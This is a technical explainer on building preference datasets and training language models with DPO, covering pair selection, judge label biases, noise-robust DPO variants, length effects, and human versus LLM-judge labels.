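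A preference set can also pair one of the model's own answers with one from another model. In He and colleagues' tests, this beat using only other models' answers by 1.4 points and using only the model's own by 2.6, but it worked only when either kind of answer could be the chosen one. The ordinary mixture averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks. The average was 23.4 when the chosen answer always came from the model itself, and 15.9 when the rejected answer always did, slightly below the model's 16.9 before training.

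He et al. attribute this to the model learning a shortcut. If its own answers always lose, it can satisfy the training objective by lowering the probability of everything it would normally write, whatever the quality. UltraFeedback had tried to avoid a similar problem by including strong and weak models from the same family.

Delta-learning pairs work well with DPO even though the source of each response always predicts its label. Melikidze and colleagues tested pairs in which Qwen3 32B always won and Qwen3 0.6B always lost. They trained a third model on these pairs, which may be why it didn't collapse. But the same pairs were much worse than random ones for training a reward model, and they lost much of their advantage when the team replaced DPO with two related methods.

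### Large or small gaps

Melikidze and colleagues had 30 open models, from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answer UltraFeedback's prompts. They then made pairs in several ways and trained the 8B version of Tülu 3 on each set. The judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and the gains are in percentage points:

| How the pair was made | Chosen score | Rejected score | Average gain, four benchmarks | Average gain without AlpacaEval 2 |
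|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Best of four against a random other one | 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Two answers likely to be strong | 4.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Best against worst of all 30 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | 4.5 | 2.9 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Predicted best against predicted worst | 4.8 | 2.0 | 12.7 | 8.3 |

Zephyr's rule, in the second row, did slightly worse than choosing two answers at random, and it requires the judge to score twice as many answers. Pairs of strong answers did worst, even though their chosen answers were among the best. The three rules that produce large gaps between the chosen and rejected answers gave much larger gains. More than half of each gain came from AlpacaEval 2, which uses an LLM judge, but these rules still did best when it was excluded.

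The last row is one of the team's own methods. A small reward model, trained on the labels collected so far, predicts a range of plausible scores for each of the 30 answers. The method draws a random score from each range and picks the answer with the highest, then draws again and picks the answer with the lowest. The judge scores only these two, and the reward model learns from the result. The random draws give answers with uncertain scores a chance of being picked, so the reward model can correct its mistakes. In a separate test with five random seeds, the method's average gain was 11.4 points. The method is therefore probably about as good as finding the true best and worst answers, but it needs only two scores per prompt instead of 30.

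With this method, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones. But all 30 models still have to answer each prompt, and in this project generating the answers took as much computing time as judging all of them. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) also proposes generating many answers and labelling only the most informative pairs, but for human labels, which cost far more than answers do. The saving is smaller with an LLM judge. Using fewer models takes less computing. Ten of them, the five largest and five smallest, did nearly as well as all 30, while the 15 largest did much worse because their answers were too similar in quality.

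He and colleagues found the opposite about very large gaps. On their scale from 0 to 9, pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 gave results 1.3 points better than pairs with a gap of 1 and 5.4 points better than pairs with a gap of 4 or more. They also got better results from prompts on which different models' answers had similar scores. The scores 9, 7, 7 and 4 have a variance of about 3.2 by their measure, which puts the prompt in the group that did worst, but LLM-jp-4's rule would keep it.

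The source of the answers may explain the conflict. Half of the answers in He and colleagues' pool came from the model they were training. Pairs with a large gap may therefore often have paired a strong model's answer with a failed answer from the model being trained, a combination that did very badly in their mixing test. In ActiveUltraFeedback, none of the answers came from the model being trained. Neither team tested this explanation, and their judges and training settings also differed.

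Both studies favour a gap of more than one point and a good chosen answer. He et al. found that pairs with a chosen answer scoring at least 8 beat pairs with one scoring 6 or less by 9.4 points. When they added their rules one at a time, requiring a high chosen score raised the average by 1.4 points, while limiting the gap raised it by only 0.5. A developer who can't test every rule should therefore start with the quality of the chosen answer. Scores of 9, 8, 8 and 7 would satisfy both LLM-jp-4's rule and the advice of He et al.

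### Checking the finished data

Length is the easiest bias to check. LLM-jp-4's developers dropped every pair in which one final answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This removes extreme cases but doesn't take into account which answer is longer. If every chosen answer had 420 tokens and every rejected one 300, the ratio would be 1.4 and all the pairs would pass, yet the model could still learn to favour longer answers. Counting how often the chosen answer is the longer one would reveal this pattern. A share well above half doesn't prove bias, but it is a reason to compare the labels with human verdicts on some of those pairs. The same method can check whether chosen answers usually have more headings, lists or bold type.

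A human spot check can find errors that summary figures hide. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time, and two students agreed with each other about 56% of the time. This suggests that GPT-4 was a reasonable annotator, but only 100 of the pairs came from UltraFeedback, and the comparison didn't reveal the false 10s.

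A random sample is good for finding common errors. If 1% of labels are badly wrong, a random sample of 200 pairs has an 87% chance of including at least one. Reviewers should also check the answers with the highest and lowest scores, because rules that pick these answers for training also pick the judge's largest errors. Argilla made its discovery by reading top-scoring answers next to their critiques.

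Lastly, the prompts must not include questions from the benchmarks that will test the model. Cui and colleagues searched for any run of 13 words that also appeared in three test sets, and removed the 48 prompts they found. They didn't check other benchmarks, and they deliberately included every question from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A model trained on the full set can't be fairly tested on TruthfulQA, and Melikidze and colleagues used a cleaned version with 60,829 prompts. A 13-word search also misses questions shorter than 13 words, so short prompts need a search for exact and near matches. Developers should run these searches before generating answers, so that they don't generate and judge several answers to a prompt they later remove.

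## Training on the labels with DPO

DPO treats every label as correct, so the model also learns from the judge's mistakes. Random mistakes mostly weaken and slow the learning, but a consistent preference for long or heavily formatted answers teaches the model to write that way.

### From a reward to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the goal of earlier preference training, which was to earn high rewards without moving far from the original model:

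$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer and $r(x,y)$ is the answer's reward. The model in training is $\pi$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is its probability of answering $x$ with $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy from before preference training. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts and the model's own answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the same answers, so it grows as the model moves away from the reference. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty.

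The best possible model for this goal has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \times \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

It multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If there are only two possible answers, equally likely at first, with rewards of 1 and 0, the better answer's probability rises to 73% when $\beta$ = 1 and above 99.99% when $\beta$ = 0.1.

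Computing $Z(x)$ is impractical because it is a sum over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Let $y^+$ be the chosen answer, $y^-$ the rejected one, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with its current parameters $\theta$. The model's preference for the chosen answer, relative to the reference model's, is

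$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

The predicted chance that the chosen answer wins is $\sigma(\beta h)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. DPO makes the recorded labels as probable as possible by minimising the average of

$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta h)$$

DPO training generates no new answers, and the reference model never changes, so a developer can compute the reference model's probabilities once and store them. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory use by about half.

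### One pair, with the label right and wrong

The product $\beta h$ is the pair's margin. Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. The second factor is the gradient weight. With $\beta$ = 0.1:

| Situation | $h$ | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
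| Model favours the chosen answer | 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| Same model, label reversed | −20 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.88 |

Once the model ranks a pair correctly, that pair has little further effect. If the label is wrong, the same pair has more than seven times the effect, in the wrong direction. The weighting is still useful when labels are right, because it concentrates training on pairs the model ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

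The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. A difference of 20 can mean that the chosen answer's log-probability rose by 10 and the rejected one's fell by 10. It can also mean that both fell, the chosen answer's by 5 and the rejected one's by 25, which makes the chosen answer about 150 times less likely than before. Lambert describes a run with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model in which the margin widened while the chosen answers' log-probability drifted down. Developers should therefore track that log-probability as well as the loss.

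### Random errors

Suppose people would always prefer one kind of answer to another, but the judge reverses 15% of the labels at random. At margin $m$, the correct labels push it up with a combined strength of 0.85 × σ(−m), and the reversed ones push it down with 0.15 × σ(m). These balance at

$$m = \log\frac{0.85}{0.15} = 1.73$$

With perfect labels there would be no balance point, and the margin would keep growing. Random errors limit how strongly the model favours the better kind of answer, but it still favours it if the error rate is below one half. The calculation applies to what a model learns from many similar pairs. Each pair usually has only one label, and a large model that trains for long enough can also memorise individual errors.

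Labelling errors also make the data less informative. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) studied a loss that corrects for randomly reversed labels. The paper's error bound implies that when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are reversed, this loss needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO does with clean labels, or about twice as many at 15% and six times as many at 30%.

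Two well-known losses use an estimate of $\varepsilon$. Write $L(m)$ for the DPO loss at margin $m$, so that $L(-m)$ is the loss with the label reversed. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, smooths the label by mixing the two:

$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)L(m) + \varepsilon L(-m)$$

Robust DPO, or rDPO, the loss that Chowdhury and colleagues introduced, subtracts the second term instead:

$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)L(m) - \varepsilon L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

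The next table shows how strongly a correct label and a reversed label each push the model when it already favours the better answer by a margin of 2. With 15% of labels reversed, the net push is 0.85 times the push from a correct label minus 0.15 times the push from a reversed one.

| Loss | Correct label | Reversed label | Net push towards the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.03 |
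| cDPO | −0.03 | 0.73 | −0.14 |
| rDPO | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.12 |

On average, rDPO gives the same gradient as perfect labels would. cDPO weakens the effect of reversed and correct labels by the same amount. In effect, it adds an assumed 15% error rate to labels that already have a real error rate of 15%, so the balance point falls from 1.73 to 1.07. Smoothing makes more sense as a way to keep margins from growing without limit when nearly all the labels are right.

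### What happens when researchers reverse labels

Chowdhury and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels on 10,000 pairs of film reviews, trained GPT-2 Large on them to write positive reviews, and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. After 1,000 steps, DPO scored 0.88 and cDPO 0.83, while rDPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. This was an easy case for the correction because the task had one clear standard and the team had already removed pairs with nearly equal scores.

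Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, ran a harder test. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and reversed up to 30% of the labels. A Skywork reward model then compared each result with a model that ordinary DPO had trained on the unaltered labels, so 50% means no damage:

| Method | No labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
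|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

With 10% of labels reversed, rDPO recovered most of the lost performance. With 30% reversed, it recovered only about a third, even though the team gave it the true reversal rate. Its correction is exact only on average, and each reversed label pushes the model toward the worse response more strongly than under DPO.

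cDPO also did poorly in *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), where it beat ordinary DPO in only 3 of 21 comparisons across three models and seven test sets, using unaltered UltraFeedback labels. It did better on safety data. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that both cDPO and rDPO slowed the decline as the share of reversed labels rose to 30%, though neither stopped it. The strongest established method there was Dr. DPO, which changes how much each pair counts and was introduced in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024).

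### Correcting individual labels

The last two methods in the table look for individual labels that contradict the model. RW-DPO, from Luo and colleagues, gives each pair a reliability weight $w$. If the model thinks the label has a probability $p$ of being right, the loss uses

$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of 0.5 makes the pair uninformative, and a weight of 0 reverses the label. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label strongly enough. PLC-DPO instead estimates how likely each label is to be right, reversed or close to a tie, then mixes three losses in those proportions.

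Both methods held up at every reversal rate, but it isn't clear that they did so by identifying the reversed labels. RW-DPO flagged only 30–31% of the reversed pairs, along with 11–13% of the others. Luo and colleagues found that the corrections in PLC-DPO's final models fell on reversed pairs no more often than chance would produce. Cho and colleagues found better detection in their own test with 20% of labels corrupted, where PLC-DPO gave a corrupted pair a higher reversal score than an untouched one about 73% of the time.

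The size of the benefit also depends on the judge. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, PLC-DPO won 76.9% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on one 80-question test when the Skywork model judged, but 61.3% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Measured from an even 50%, the gain was less than half as large with Claude as the judge.

These methods need a model that has already learned something from the pairs. Without the initial period of ordinary DPO and the limit on low-confidence corrections, PLC-DPO's average win rate on four test sets fell from 59.0% to 48.9%, below ordinary DPO. These methods are worth testing when the labels contain many scattered errors and rechecking them would cost too much.

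### Errors that follow a pattern

Suppose a judge compares two equally good kinds of answer and chooses the longer kind 72% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B's score on Soumik's padded answers would mean roughly this if there were no ties. A fair judge would choose each kind half the time, and the margin that minimises the loss would be 0. With this judge it is log(0.72/0.28), or 0.94 in favour of length. More pairs would make the estimate of 0.94 more precise without moving it towards 0. The same happens if the judge favours markdown, because the loss does not distinguish a preference for formatting from a preference for accuracy.

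Luo and colleagues compared the two kinds of error in simulations where they knew the true preference. They measured the angle between the direction a method learned and the correct one, averaged over reversal rates of 10–40%. DPO was off by about 22 degrees when the reversals were random and about 34 degrees when they depended on a feature unrelated to quality. rDPO had the same angles as DPO in both cases, because it corrects the strength of the learned preference and not its direction. Even RW-DPO only reduced the 34 degrees to about 32.

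Correcting individual labels helps little here because the preferences of a model that has learned to favour long answers match the biased labels and conflict with correct labels that favour a short answer. A method that changes labels when they conflict with the model's preferences may therefore change the correct ones. Fixing such a bias requires adjusting for the feature itself, here length, in either the labels or the loss.

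### Longer answers

DPO can lengthen answers even with an unbiased judge, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Raising the log-probability of every token by 0.05 adds 20 to the log-ratio of a 400-token answer and 5 to that of a 100-token answer. The same change per token therefore affects the loss more when the answer is long.

Park and Ermon (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO significantly exploited length in summarisation and dialogue. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) modified the loss to reduce the influence of length on each answer's likelihood. The trained models wrote answers that were 10–40% shorter while scoring better than those from existing methods.

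Growth in length isn't inevitable, though. In *SP2DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models on UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO. In all four, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose more than the raw one, which suggests that the models didn't improve mainly by writing more. Mistral 7B gained 13.7 points on the raw measure and 18.9 on the controlled one, while Gemma 3 4B lost 0.8 and gained 2.1. The team had picked the best of three $\beta$ values by the length-controlled score, which favours this pattern.

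One remedy is to include a length penalty, as Park and Ermon do. If the training goal subtracts $\alpha$ for every token, the same derivation as before gives

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta h + \alpha\left(|y^+| - |y^-|\right)\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Length now accounts for part of the label, much as it does in style control. With $\alpha$ = 0.01, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer starts with a gradient weight of 0.27 instead of 0.50, and one that is 100 tokens shorter starts with 0.73. Park and Ermon report win rates up to 20% better when they controlled for length. This remedy suits labels that favour length too strongly, but too large a penalty would also discourage useful detail.

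Length-normalised losses use an average per token instead of a sum. The Allen Institute for AI's variant for Tülu 3 divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens. SimPO also removes the reference model:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The chosen answer's lead should exceed the target $\gamma$. Dropping the reference model saves memory but removes the penalty for moving away from it. The Tülu 3 variant keeps that penalty. According to Lambert, Liquid AI used length-normalised DPO for its LFM2 models in 2025.

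Normalising removes the extra influence that long answers have on the loss, and it is most useful when the answers in a pair differ greatly in length. It doesn't change the labels, so if the judge usually chose the longer answer, the model can still learn to write long answers. It also doesn't necessarily improve quality. Cho and colleagues tested a version called DPO-LN, which changed only the scale of the margin, probably by normalising for length. It won an average of 51.2% of comparisons with ordinary DPO across four test sets.

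### A different β for each pair

Ordinary DPO uses the same $\beta$ whether the rejected answer contains a dangerous error or is just slightly less polished. SP2DPO sets it separately for each pair. Language models rate the size of the gap between the answers and their confidence that the label is right, both from 0 to 1, under instructions not to reward length. The formula is

$$\beta_i = 0.03 + 0.27 \times \text{gap} \times \text{confidence}$$

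A clear factual error with a gap of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 gets a $\beta$ of 0.22. A doubtful difference in style with a gap of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.5 gets a $\beta$ of 0.06.

This differs from multiplying the loss by a weight, because $\beta$ also determines how soon a pair's gradient fades as $h$ grows. At the start, a pair with a $\beta$ of 0.3 has a gradient ten times as large as one with 0.03. But it reaches a margin of 2 when $h$ is only 6.7, while the other needs 67. Once $h$ passes about 10, the low-$\beta$ pair has the larger gradient. This explains why He, Zhou and colleagues associate a large $\beta$ with stronger updates, which is right early in training, while Lambert associates it with staying close to the reference model, which is right later.

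The method is most useful when the raters spot a wrong label. If the model already favours the other answer by a log-ratio margin of 20, lowering $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.03 reduces the gradient from the wrong label to about a fifteenth of its size.

The measured gains are small. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | Ordinary DPO, best of three β values | Random β for each pair | SP2DPO, default ratings | SP2DPO, best version |
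|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 7.5% | 6.0% | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.1% | 39.4% | 41.0% | 42.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.6% | – | – | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.8% | 32.0% | 34.2% | 34.2% |

The ratings contain useful information, since the default version beat random values on all three models where the team ran both. But the default never beat ordinary DPO with a well-chosen $\beta$. The best version beat it on two of four models, though the team picked that version using the same benchmark. The default has three raters judge each of the 59,960 pairs with three prompts, which takes about 540,000 calls, while tuning ordinary DPO took three training runs per model. SP2DPO therefore makes most sense when a developer can reuse the ratings to train many models on the same pairs.

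## Choosing between human and model labels for training

Human labels cost far more than labels from an LLM judge, so a developer needs to know whether people would notice the difference in the finished model. Across two early studies that tested this, models trained on judge labels did somewhat worse than those trained on human labels at following general instructions, about as well at summarizing and helpful dialogue, and better at avoiding harm.

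### Two early comparisons

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 10,000 instructions, then had it write two answers to each of another 10,000. Sixteen crowdworkers chose the better answer in each pair, at a total cost of $3,000. The team trained one model on these labels and others on automatic labels. Crowdworkers then compared each model's answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model from 2022, on a test set of 805 instructions:

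| Training labels | Win rate, rated by people |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| GPT-4 with a single prompt | 50% |
| 13 simulated annotators, with a quarter of labels reversed | 43% |

GPT-4's labels gave about half the improvement that human labels did. With 805 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 5-point gap has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±4.7 points, and the true gap could be close to zero.

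The simulated annotators were combinations of different models and prompts, and the team reversed some of their labels to imitate human inconsistency. Training on those labels gave no improvement, so consistency seems to be an advantage in a judge. The crowdworkers' labels were also inconsistent, with an average error of 0.35 against a majority vote, compared with 0.10 for GPT-4 and 0.43 for the noisy simulation, but training on them produced the best model. This is probably because the people who rated the models had similar tastes to the people who labelled the pairs.

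The crowdworkers preferred longer answers, and answers more than doubled in length during training. The crowdworkers also gave the 7B model a higher win rate than ChatGPT, 55.1% to 52.9%, after the team had told ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters. Switching to human labels therefore doesn't remove length bias.

The team trained all of these models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) rather than DPO. PPO trains a reward model on the labels and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the chat model's reward. The team tested DPO only with simulated annotators, where DPO and PPO had the same win rate, 46.8%.

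Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a study first released in 2023, started with pairs that people had already labelled. Google's PaLM 2 Large labelled them again, seeing each pair in both orders. The team trained a reward model on each set of labels and used it to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model, again with reinforcement learning instead of DPO. People rated the results:

| Measure | Starting model | Human labels | Judge labels |
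|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue, preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Share of answers rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, the model trained on judge labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. Neither result differed significantly from 50%, but that doesn't prove the models are equal. Detecting a true win rate of 52% takes about 6,600 decisive votes, by Wilson Lee's rule for sample sizes.

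The judge didn't need to be larger than the model being trained. When a PaLM 2 model of the same size labelled the summaries, people preferred the result to the starting model 68% of the time. Lee and colleagues estimate that judge labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

### Evidence from DPO and reward models

Nobody seems to have repeated this design at scale with DPO, human raters and a current judge. The closest study from 2026 is Galatolo and Beloucif's *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*. They used 500 human labels to train a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts from a language model's internal activations which answer people would choose. They then used the probe to label up to 50,000 pairs for DPO.

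In a check with four annotators and 250 pairs of answers, the DPO model trained on the probe's labels did worse than one trained on 50,000 human labels, but clearly better than one trained on random labels. The probe matched only 57–62% of the human labels, so a good LLM judge might do better. Still, the result shows that people can notice the damage from inaccurate automatic labels.

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Mohta and colleagues in which models trained on labels from language models did consistently worse than models trained on human labels across several tasks.

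UltraFeedback gives indirect evidence about what human labels add. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-4's scores alone and another on those scores plus three sets of human preferences. They then tested how often each predicted people's choices:

| Human data set | GPT-4 scores only | With human data added |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI Summarization | 66.8% | 74.0% |
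| Stanford SHP | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| Average | 66.8% | 71.0% |

The added human data came from the first three sources. Accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points on those sources and by 0.1 points on WebGPT, which neither model had trained on. The reward model seems to have learned the preferences of those particular annotators from the human labels, and little about people's preferences in general. Human labels are therefore much more valuable to a developer who can collect them from the intended users than to one who downloads labels collected by others.

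### Preferences that judges miss

Norms for advertising in chatbot answers are still forming. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 258 conversations and put an advertisement before, early in, late in or after each answer. People compared every pair of placements on six questions, such as which version read more smoothly and which they preferred overall. They did this once with the ad marked as sponsored and once with it unmarked.

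Eight frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted the human verdicts without seeing any examples. The team also used DPO to train Qwen3 8B as a judge, rather than as a chat model, on verdicts from other conversations. With three possible verdicts, random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Judge | Ad marked as sponsored | Ad unmarked |
|---|---|---|
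| Qwen3 8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Best frontier model | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3 8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The trained model had an advantage because it saw how often these annotators call a tie, and that rate has little to do with taste in advertising. A fairer test would give the frontier models some examples too. The scores also look low partly because only one person answered each question about a comparison, and another person might have disagreed.

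The pattern in the judges' errors matters more for training. People preferred an unmarked ad late in the answer and a marked one after it. With one exception, in the unmarked condition, every frontier model preferred the ad after the answer in both conditions. A chat model trained on their labels would learn that placement regardless of marking, and more pairs wouldn't correct it. A majority vote of all eight was also less accurate than the trained 8B model. (A developer might still decide that people's taste in unmarked advertising is a poor thing to train on.)

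*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,249 comparisons of scientific answers made by 102 researchers. It used regression to separate the effect of citations from that of length and content. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of sources raised an answer's chance of being preferred by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points.

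Four open-weight judges gave variety more weight, at 5.2 to 7.5 points, but differed on the number of citations. Skywork-Critic 70B penalised extra citations by 12.8 points, while Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B showed no clear effect. Training on labels from two judges that agree with people about equally often overall could therefore give a model quite different habits.

In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, people also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, by 10.1 points. The judges showed no comparable penalty. They did react when the team deliberately damaged reference lists, but they penalised incorrect past years more than impossible future ones, which suggests that they weren't properly checking the references. Only the people could open the cited sources, so giving a judge the sources might close part of the gap. People also had a crude preference for length.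 In this set, a longer answer gained 21.4 points with them, about twice the largest effect for any judge.

Taste also varies between groups of people. The PRISM dataset contains preferences from diverse populations and records each annotator's background. Galatolo and Beloucif found that a base model's activations differed clearly between the answers these people chose and the ones they rejected. After ordinary preference training, the difference shrank or disappeared. They conclude that aligned models are poor judges for people outside the mainstream. The evidence is indirect because it comes from the models' activations, not their verdicts.

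Their test of small judges is more direct. Qwen3 14B matched 71.2% of GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback, but only 47.2% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. HH-RLHF is noisy, with annotators agreeing about 63% of the time, but the probe matched 57–62% of its labels, which shows that they contain a preference the judge missed.

### Disagreement that one label hides

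A single label per pair doesn't show how often annotators disagree. MultiPref, which Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, keeps each annotator's label. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it has 10,461 pairs of answers with four labels each, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. About 26% of the labels are ties.

*Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the two groups differed considerably on individual pairs but ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order. The matching rankings are reassuring for a benchmark, but DPO trains on the individual pairs, so the choice of annotators can matter much more in training.

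Suppose three of four annotators prefer answer A. A majority label tells DPO only that A is better. The developer can instead weight the losses for both possible labels by the votes, with $m$ as the margin in favour of A:

$$0.75\,L(m) + 0.25\,L(-m)$$

This loss is lowest at $m = \log(0.75/0.25)$, or 1.10, where the model's implied preference for A is 75%. It is the cDPO loss with each pair's share of minority votes in place of the error rate. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses such vote shares to train ensembles of reward models.

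Repeated calls to one judge are a poor substitute for these votes. In *AlpacaFarm*, GPT-4's labels varied far less than the crowdworkers' did, so four calls to GPT-4 would return the same label for many pairs on which people disagree.

*RE-PO* (2025) instead estimates how reliable each of MultiPref's 227 annotators is and adjusts DPO accordingly. It reports gains over ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. AlpacaEval 2 uses an LLM judge, so these gains don't show that the annotators would prefer the new models. The labels alone also may not show whether an annotator who often disagrees with the rest is careless or has unusual taste.

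### Dividing the work between judges and people

LLM judges are consistent and inexpensive, and they cover more subjects than most human annotators. People know what their own community wants, can respond to practices new to the models, and supply a standard that doesn't come from another model. Much recent work tries to combine these advantages.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports agreement rates for several ways of labelling, on two groups of tasks. Language models alone reached 75% and 63%, and people working without them reached 81% and 76%. Models with human curation reached 87% and 77%, or 93% and 84% when the pipeline also retrieved relevant examples. Combining models and people helped most on objective tasks, where a model with tools can check answers that annotators may lack the expertise to check themselves.

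Simply pooling human and judge labels may not help. Lee and colleagues found that it brought no improvement over human labels alone. The alternative is to send people the pairs where their labels matter most. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues used MultiPref to train a model that predicts which mixture of human and model labels will produce the best reward model.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for the judge's probable mistakes:

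1. A judge labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The reward model scores both answers in each pair, and the program subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen one's.
3. If the difference is large and positive, say 3.1, the judge's label stays. If it is strongly negative, say −2.8, the program reverses the label without asking anyone. People label pairs from the doubtful region between these extremes.
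4. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the judge labels that look safest, and the process repeats.

On HH-RLHF and a set of summaries, this method matched the quality of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human work. DPO models trained on the resulting labels did better than models trained on fully human labels, possibly because the human labels also contained errors.

The method is good at finding labels that contradict the judge's usual pattern, but much weaker when the pattern itself is wrong. If a judge always prefers ads placed after the answer, the reward model learns the same rule and gives those pairs large positive differences, so people rarely see them. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample of the confident labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 50 pairs out of 50,000. That would reveal a judge that had misunderstood the whole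 task, but could easily miss one that was wrong about a single kind of prompt. A developer should also send people a random sample from each important kind of prompt.

People can also improve the judge itself by writing down the reasons for their labels. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, used preference data in which annotators had explained each choice in a sentence or two. During training, one copy of the model is given the explanation, and a second copy without it learns to match the first's word probabilities, so the final judge works without explanations. If an annotator wrote that an answer "correctly includes" something, for example, the first copy becomes much more likely to name correctness as a criterion.

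Compared with rewarding the judge only for correct verdicts, training it on reasons raised a 30B model's accuracy from 74.1% to 80.5% on chat and from 71.8% to 79.2% on factuality. On one of two maths tests, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 84.2%. The reasons are therefore most useful when the hard part is choosing a standard. Each judge also picked the best of eight creative-writing answers. The picks of the judge trained on reasons won 63.2% of comparisons with a reference, against 55.6% for the other judge's picks. Claude Sonnet 5 decided those comparisons, so people might see a smaller difference.

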